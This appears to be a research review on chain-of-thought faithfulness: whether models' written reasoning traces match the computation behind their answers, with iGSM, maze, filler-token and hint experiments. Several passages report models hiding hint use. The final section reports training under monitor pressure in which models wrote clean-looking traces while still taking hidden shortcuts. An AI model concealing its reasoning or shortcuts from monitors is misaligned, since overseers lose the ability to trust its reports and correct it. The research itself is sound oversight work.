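Ye and colleagues then looked for this plan in the models' internal states. They froze a trained model, added the name of a quantity to the problem, and trained a small classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the question required that quantity. On problems with 15 operations, the classifier was right 99.8% of the time before the model had written any of its solution. When they changed the question to ask about a different quantity in the same problem, the classifier was right 93.4% of the time. The same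 method did much worse on an untrained network, so most of the information came from what the model had learned.

A classifier can find information that a model doesn't use, but these models' mistakes are some evidence that they did use it. When a model calculated an unneeded quantity, the classifier had usually marked that quantity as needed. Before seeing the question, the models also represented which quantities depended on which, including quantities that turned out to be irrelevant. This method is general but not very human, since people usually work backwards from the question.

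### Right answers with invalid traces

Ye and colleagues reported only solutions that were correct throughout. Puduppully and colleagues scored the answer and the trace separately. They trained models with 124 million parameters on valid, minimal traces for problems with up to 15 operations, and tested them on 4,096 problems at each level.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
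| Right answer | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Right answer and valid trace | 98.3% | 77.0% | 39.7% |
| Share of right answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 42% of all traces were valid, compared with 68% of traces that reached the right answer. A right answer is therefore still evidence of a valid trace, but far weaker evidence than at 15 operations, where 99.5% of traces with right answers were valid.

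As in the Tower of Hanoi, the model became less reliable per step on longer problems. Its accuracy fell from 98.3% at 15 operations to 39.7% at 23, whereas a constant error rate per operation would have left it at about 97%.

The 31.6% comes from 750 right answers with invalid traces. The next table shows what was wrong with the traces.

| Problem with the trace | Number |
|---|---|
| The program could not parse it | 352 |
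| It used a symbol out of order or defined it twice | 14 |
| It defined a quantity that isn't in the problem | 6 |
| A wrong input had the same value as the right one, or gave the same result | 234 |
| A wrong value was later multiplied by zero | 119 |
| A wrong value reached the answer without changing it | 20 |
| A wrong value was never used again | 4 |
| Other | 1 |

Many of these errors did not change the final answer because a quantity in the problem was zero. In one problem, the model had to multiply the number of mitral valves in a cheetah by the number of cells in each valve. It used the number of cells in the pericardium, a different organ, but the cheetah had no mitral valves, so the product was zero either way. Multiplication by zero makes 0 a common answer, and a model that always gave it would be right about 15% of the time. With larger numbers and fewer zeros, most such errors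 would lead to wrong answers, so a smaller share of right answers would probably have invalid traces.

Some of the 750 traces may also contain no real mistake in reasoning. The traces that the program couldn't parse include one with a capital U in place of a lower-case u, and the 234 may include harmless substitutions like A for Q. But the program also accepts some traces it should reject, because of its blind spot about operations. The most serious group is probably the 384 traces that are well formed and arithmetically correct but don't match the problem. They make up about 16% of the right answers, and a reader could spot them only by going back to the question.

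The models in this study were also weaker than the originals. Puduppully and colleagues followed the same recipe but got 39.7% fully valid solutions at 23 operations, where Ye and colleagues reported 76.8%. Doubling the training raised this only to 41.3%. If the original model solved 76.8% of the problems with valid traces, at most 23.2% of its right answers could have had invalid ones. The study is better evidence that models reach right answers through invalid traces than of how often they do, since this happened in all three runs that Puduppully and colleagues checked, for about 30% of right answers.

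### Training on wrong traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces, always paired with the right answers. For some models, they gave each problem a trace from a different problem. For others, they shuffled the tokens in the first sentences of each trace. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
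|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on traces from other problems answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, even though it wrote about unrelated things like canned peas. This doesn't show that the content of a trace is irrelevant, because the model trained without any traces did better, at 88%. More than half of the test problems took five operations or fewer, and a model can evidently solve most of these without writing anything down. On problems with 15 operations, the accuracy of the model trained on irrelevant traces was 20%, and on longer problems it fell to roughly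 what a model would get by always answering 0.

The shuffled traces did improve accuracy. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model was 75% accurate at 15 operations, although none of its traces passed the check. The model that had no traces was 25% accurate. Shuffling the first 10% did almost no harm, even though it scrambled about 21% of the tokens because the shuffled part was always extended to the end of a sentence.

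But a shuffled trace still contains the right names and numbers. In one example, the model wrote a block of scrambled text and then continued in proper sentences, using 13 and 22 as the values of two quantities it had never properly defined. Both values were correct and appeared in the scrambled block. The experiment therefore shows that a trace can be useful even if a person can't follow it, but it doesn't show that a meaningless trace can be useful, because the shuffled trace still carried intermediate results.

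### Does the model choose what to calculate?

The case that the model plans rested partly on its short solutions, but the solutions it was trained on were also as short as possible. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. At 15 operations, only 40% of its traces were minimal, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary model. A model therefore learns from its training data whether to write short solutions. This doesn't explain how the ordinary model identifies which quantities are relevant in a new problem, which it must still do to leave out the rest.

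A second test is more informative. In training, the question is always about the final quantity in the graph, on which no other quantity depends, so a model could learn to calculate that quantity without paying attention to the question. To test for this, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about another quantity, as Ye and colleagues had done. In the marsh problem, the new question might be how many salivary glands a manatee has, which the model can answer without calculating the organs per manatee or per marsh.

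Among correctly answered problems generated with 20 operations, the share of traces with an unneeded quantity rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant sentences. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities were ones that the original question required. In the marsh problem, this would mean calculating the organs but not the walruses.

Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the model's brevity fails this test. That seems too strong, because over 90% of the correct solutions were still minimal. A model that ignored the new question would have calculated the old chain almost every time. The results fit a model that usually calculates only what the question needs but sometimes repeats a pattern learned in training. Ye and colleagues had found a similar number of unneeded quantities, between 0.1 and 0.2 per solution, and emphasised how few there were.

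### Search traces in mazes

In an earlier study, *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers trained small models to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Each line of a trace records a cell and these two distances, so a program can replay the search and reject a trace that enters a wall or visits a cell out of order.

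The models learned from correct traces, traces from other mazes, or solutions alone. The table shows how often they found a path.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Solutions alone | Correct traces | Traces from other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Caves with open areas | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same type | Not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
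| Randomly placed walls | Caves with open areas | Not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

In the maze task, the irrelevant traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83%, whereas in iGSM they gave no benefit. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the tasks are hard in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes have a different structure but the same size, while a longer iGSM problem needs more steps that depend on each other. The form of the answer may also matter. A path is a list of moves, so a model can work through the maze as it writes the answer, but an iGSM answer is a single number.

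It's less clear why training on irrelevant traces should work better than training on correct ones. A model trained on correct traces may rely on the trace it writes, so a mistake in the search leads to a wrong path, whereas a model trained on irrelevant traces may have learned to ignore its trace.

Even with correct training traces, validity fell on harder mazes. Among correctly solved mazes, 87.9% of traces were valid when the search was about as long as in training, but only 51.8% when it was longest. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths sometimes made traces less valid. For the model trained on mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid traces among its correct solutions fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on mazes without loops also became more accurate, and about 98% of its traces remained valid.

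### Dots instead of words

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested whether even meaningless tokens can help, by replacing the reasoning trace with a row of dots. The main task was to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. On lists of 12 items, a small transformer got 100% right with dots and 66%, which is close to guessing, without them.

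The dots help because the model computes at every token, whatever the token is. It can add one pair of items at one dot and other pairs at other dots. This works only for calculations that can run in parallel. Dots can't pass a written result from one step to the next, so they don't let a transformer carry out an arbitrarily long chain of dependent steps. This fits the iGSM results, where irrelevant traces didn't help on long problems.

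The models also needed special training to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues had to mix in examples showing the sum of each pair. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on slightly longer lists. Models whose written examples solved the problem step by step also failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

Large models no longer need this training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3 on small systems of equations, such as finding 3y − 79 when x = 51 and y = 2x − 21. Adding dots between the question and the answer raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. The researchers could read intermediate values from the model's activations at the dots. When they copied these activations from one problem into another, the answer changed about 35% of the time, so the model was using what it had stored there.

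They made the same measurements while DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps. Each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down, so the written steps followed the calculation on these simple problems with a fixed format. The dots show that a model can calculate something it doesn't write, but they don't show that its written steps are unrelated to its calculations.

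### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on both the maze study and the re-examination of iGSM, has a broader explanation for results like these. He told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, writing a trace is like mumbling to jog one's memory. The words can be meaningless as long as they make the right answer more likely to come next, although related words may help.

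Kambhampati and colleagues express part of this idea as an inequality. For a problem $T$, there may be some extra text $E$ such that

$$P(\text{right answer} \mid T + E) > P(\text{right answer} \mid T).$$

Training then teaches the model to produce a helpful $E$ for each problem, whether or not people can read it. They call this a speculative direction for research. The inequality alone can't settle the dispute, because a correct derivation would also make the right answer more likely.

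Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. He told Quanta Magazine, in discussing the company's proof about unit distances, that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could look at the chain of thought. OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Readers can use it to confirm that the argument is sound, but not to judge how closely the original trace resembled human reasoning. William Merrill, who worked on the dots study, said in the same article that a chain of thought isn't guaranteed to be meaningful.

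The iGSM results don't fully support either side. Correct traces raised accuracy at 23 operations from 18% to 58%, while traces from other problems were useless on long problems. That is hard to explain if the words only triggered recall. The model also can't have retrieved whole solutions, because it was never trained on one that long. Kambhampati could answer that it combined familiar pieces. But if it can combine them correctly in new problems of any length, it has a general method, even if we call that retrieval. The evidence for retrieval is that the model combines the pieces correctly less often as problems grow longer, and that it sometimes follows the question it would have met in training.

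These results all come from small models or simple tasks. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly to frontier models and don't claim to have measured faithfulness. An invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

The same kind of check could work on larger models. GSM-Infinite, a benchmark for large models with a similar design to iGSM, already has the graphs needed to check each step, but Puduppully and colleagues note that it scores only the final answers. It also uses ordinary arithmetic, so coincidences should hide fewer errors than they do in arithmetic modulo 23. A model with a reliable method should produce valid traces for nearly all its right answers, however many operations a problem needs. If a model instead relies on resemblance to familiar solutions, the share of its right answers with invalid traces should rise as problems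 get longer, as it did in the small models.

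## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. It relied partly on stored patterns for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that a model can describe a correct method that differs from the one it used. Unlike the small models trained on iGSM, which sometimes reached right answers through invalid steps, Haiku gave valid steps, so a step-level grader would find no error.

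Two models can write the same valid solution to the lamp problem. One may need each line to work out the next, while the other recognises the problem and writes steps that lead to an answer it already has. Good marks for the steps are evidence of a working method only in the first case. Researchers look for the difference by putting a hint in the question and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it, or by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

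### Hints in the question

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models a hint by showing them solved multiple-choice questions with the options reordered so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

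In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues turned this into a more systematic test. Here is how it would work with the school question about heat, light and sound.

1. The tester asks the question alone, and the model answers B, energy.
2. The tester asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, electricity.
3. The tester keeps the case only if the model switches to D.
4. The tester reads the trace. If it acknowledges the professor's opinion, the trace counts as faithful. If it only argues that electrical appliances produce heat, light and sound, it counts as unfaithful.

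"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" used six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA, including metadata and grading code that revealed the answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend on the method used to classify the traces, since three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

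A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a tester who grades only the final answer would miss most of them. Young suspects that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that a final answer usually gives reasons for the choice and leaves out how the model arrived at it.

### What a missing hint shows

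Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can leave something out and still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. They tested three small models, and the hint test classed at least 80% of traces as unfaithful. Replacing those traces with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, so the traces had affected the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

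Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that single traces are often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each trace has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent traces will include at least one mention 89% of the time. A person checking a model's work normally sees one trace, and most single traces would still leave the hint out. When the hint was in metadata or a visual mark, sampling more traces hardly raised the chance of a mention.

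A hint can also affect an answer through the written reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can influence a series of small choices, each of which looks plausible. In the school question, the professor's opinion might lead the model to think about appliances first, and electricity would then seem a reasonable conclusion. The answer depends on the written reasoning, but the reader can't see why the reasoning went that way, and it may contain no logical gap.

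Barez and colleagues describe another case, in which a trigonometry problem included the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8 that led to 4, and an analysis of its internal activations showed that it had chosen 0.8 by working backwards from the hint.

### Cutting and altering steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the model's written reasoning. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. The researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let the model continue from there. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%.

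The model followed the altered step, but the multiple-choice format could easily have hidden this. The option nearest to 6% was 7.2%, which was also the model's original answer. If the model had chosen it again, it would have appeared to ignore the change.

The next table shows some results for a model with 175 billion parameters. The last column is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over mistakes at different points in the trace.

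| Task | Accuracy without a trace | With a trace | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 31% |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 7% |

On ARC Easy, writing a trace helped the model little, and mistakes in the trace usually didn't change its answer. On LogiQA, writing a trace also barely improved accuracy, but mistakes in it changed nearly a third of the answers, so a model can depend on reasoning that barely helps it.

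Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure the effect of each step separately. They slightly alter the numbers in one step, ask for the answer immediately, and record how much the probability of the model's original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score is the average size of the two changes:

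$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

Suppose 36,000 joules becomes 36,004 in the lamp solution. The model's probability of giving 34,200 might fall from 0.9 to 0.8 if the earlier steps are intact. It might fall further, from 0.6 to 0.1, if those steps are altered, because the model then relies more on this line. The score would be the average of the two drops, (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3.

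Most real steps score far lower. On MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also trained a Nemotron model on shortened traces, which reduced its average response on MATH from 732 tokens to 488 with no loss of accuracy. They call this a 66% reduction, but 488 is about two thirds of 732, so the reduction is one third.

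A low score doesn't show that the model had reached the answer before it wrote the step. If a trace states the same result twice, altering one copy may have no effect because the model can use the other. Low scores for some self-checks are more troubling, because a marker who gives credit for checking may be rewarding text that the model doesn't use. In one example, the trace contained a correct check, but when the researchers altered the numbers before it and asked for the answer again, the model still gave the wrong answer.

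### Easy and hard questions

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) studied when an altered step matters. They took solutions with right answers and at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If they changed 36,000 to 30,000 in the lamp solution, the model could do one of three things:

- carry on as if the line were correct and still reach 34,200
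- notice the mistake, correct it in writing and reach 34,200
- use the altered value and answer 28,500

The table shows how often three models gave a wrong answer after the change, with their ordinary accuracy in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
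| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, an altered step did more damage on tasks that the model found harder. Gemma's damage rate ranged from 7.5% to 53.7% across MMLU subjects, although the format and the kinds of alteration were the same. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason at length, fits the pattern less well because it recovered from most alterations even on tasks where its accuracy was low.

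The first row alone could be misleading, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in GSM8K but statements in the other two. They therefore tested both kinds of alteration on GSM8K and on a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard.

| Alteration | GSM8K | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| A number | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| A statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of alteration did more damage on the harder task. Jia and Mu report that, across all their tests, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains, not of the total variation. The kind of alteration also clearly mattered on hard arithmetic.

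Some of the wrong answers on BIG-Bench Hard were scoring errors. When people checked a random sample, the rate on that benchmark was 24%, compared with 44% under the automatic labels for the same sample. The rate was 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

### What models can do without writing

The obvious explanation is that models can answer easy questions without written reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared the accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters with and without written reasoning.

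| Benchmark | Without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% | 91.1% |
| MATH | 16.8% | 84.3% |
| MMLU | 74.1% | 78.7% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 90.5% | 90.5% |

On ARC Challenge, the written reasoning did not raise the score, so even a perfect explanation on that benchmark is weak evidence of how the model found the answer.

The GSM8K results need a different explanation. Qwen could solve fewer than a quarter of these problems without writing, yet Gemma recovered from an altered step in 96% of cases. These are different models, but the results probably differ because Jia and Mu let Gemma keep writing after the alteration, so it could redo the calculation. If so, Gemma could do without any one line but still needed to write. Jia and Mu therefore go too far in calling the reasoning "decorative" on GSM8K. A solver that understands the problem would also be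 expected to spot a wrong number and work around it.

As models improve, they can solve harder problems without writing out the steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without writing any steps, and 100% when the researchers inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. Lanham and colleagues had found no benefit from such filler in 2023. Even if GPT-5.5 writes out every step of a long multiplication correctly, it may not have needed those steps to get the answer.

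Models should remain unable to do some tasks without written reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that when a task is inherently serial, meaning each step needs the result of the last, no training method can compress the reasoning into a few tokens. For tasks that a transformer can solve in one pass, erasing the written reasoning doesn't hurt performance. A tester can't tell by reading a question which kind it is for a given model, so the model has to attempt it without writing out its reasoning. This takes some care because models often reason in writing even when the prompt tells them not to, according to *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026).

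Harder questions don't always make a model depend more on its written reasoning. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two Qwen models chains of two to six lookups among invented names. For example, Mip's friend is Dax, Dax's boss is Wug, and Fep's boss is Tor. When asked for the boss of Mip's friend, the model writes "Dax" and then answers "Wug". The researchers kept the written word "Dax" but replaced the model's internal activations at that word with those from a run in which it had written "Fep". If the answer changed to "Tor", the model had used the content of the step.

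This happened for 76.9% of the steps with the 4-billion-parameter model, and the rate hardly changed with the number of lookups. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 68.4% for two lookups to 29.7% for six. When the written word was edited instead, the larger model's answer changed 88.2% of the time, so text edits may somewhat overstate how much a model relies on a step. The gap between the two rates was largest on the shortest chains.

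The smaller model may have written steps that it was too weak to use properly. Lanham and colleagues found something similar: on six of their eight tasks, the trace changed the answer most often for a 13-billion-parameter model, and less often for smaller and larger ones. A model may therefore depend most on its trace for problems it can solve only by writing out its reasoning, and less for problems that are too easy or too hard for it.

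### Is a trace an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone does not adequately explain a model's answer. They say an explanation must include every factor that causally mattered, leave out steps that made no difference, and correctly describe how the factors led to the answer. They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and it labeled 21.7% as relying on traces as accounts of what models do internally. An earlier version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), put the figure at almost 25%.

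METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, takes a more favourable view of reasoning traces in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It treats a trace as a scratchpad, which should be most informative when a model needs it. A model can use a professor's opinion without working anything out, so it has no need to write about it, and the omission is only weak evidence about traces on harder tasks.

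METR tested this with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. Each came with a clue to the answer, and some clues took work to decode. In one, an email contains a puzzle about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and a reply says to add 4 to the solution. The model has to work out that 8 + 3 + 4 = 15. Since it couldn't solve the original problem, a right answer almost certainly meant it had used the clue.

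Among 21,272 traces with clues that the models could not decode without writing, METR found only three that plausibly hid both the clue and the steps for decoding it. This is strong evidence that models write down work they can't do silently, but the count depends on a lenient standard. A trace passed if it showed the decoding steps, even if it falsely attributed them to a dream. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, the models failed fairly often, even with complex clues. The prompt also pushed the models to use the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore.

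The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace may be part of the computation on hard tasks and want researchers to check this task by task. METR accepts that traces can omit or misstate what influenced a model. METR's result is more useful to a tester who wants to know whether a model has a method, because the decoding steps are the method. The result applies only to items that the model solves with written reasoning and fails without it.

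Even on those items, a model may take a step that doesn't appear in its trace. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models don't always put into words the internal concepts that drive their answers. When a step is missing, a tester can check by asking for it separately.

### Training on the trace

Developers can weaken the link between a trace and a model's behaviour by rewarding traces for looking good. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues, who included a monitor's verdict on the trace in the training reward. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces while still carrying out the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch.

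*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports a similar effect. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those percentages refer to all the shortcuts taken, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took before the penalty, it mentioned about 89 and hid 11. After the penalty, it would have taken about 55, mentioning about 35 and hiding 20. The total would have fallen by nearly half, but someone who counted only the mentions would have overestimated the improvement and missed the rise in hidden shortcuts. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

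Rewarding only the final answer avoids this pressure, but it doesn't guarantee an informative trace. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. But Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3.

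These results are a problem for anyone who wants to use graded reasoning both to train models and to test them. A developer can reward the rationale in the final answer and leave the trace ungraded, although training on the rationale may still affect the trace. An outside tester needs to know whether the developer graded traces in training, because a clean trace is weaker evidence if training rewarded the model for writing clean traces.
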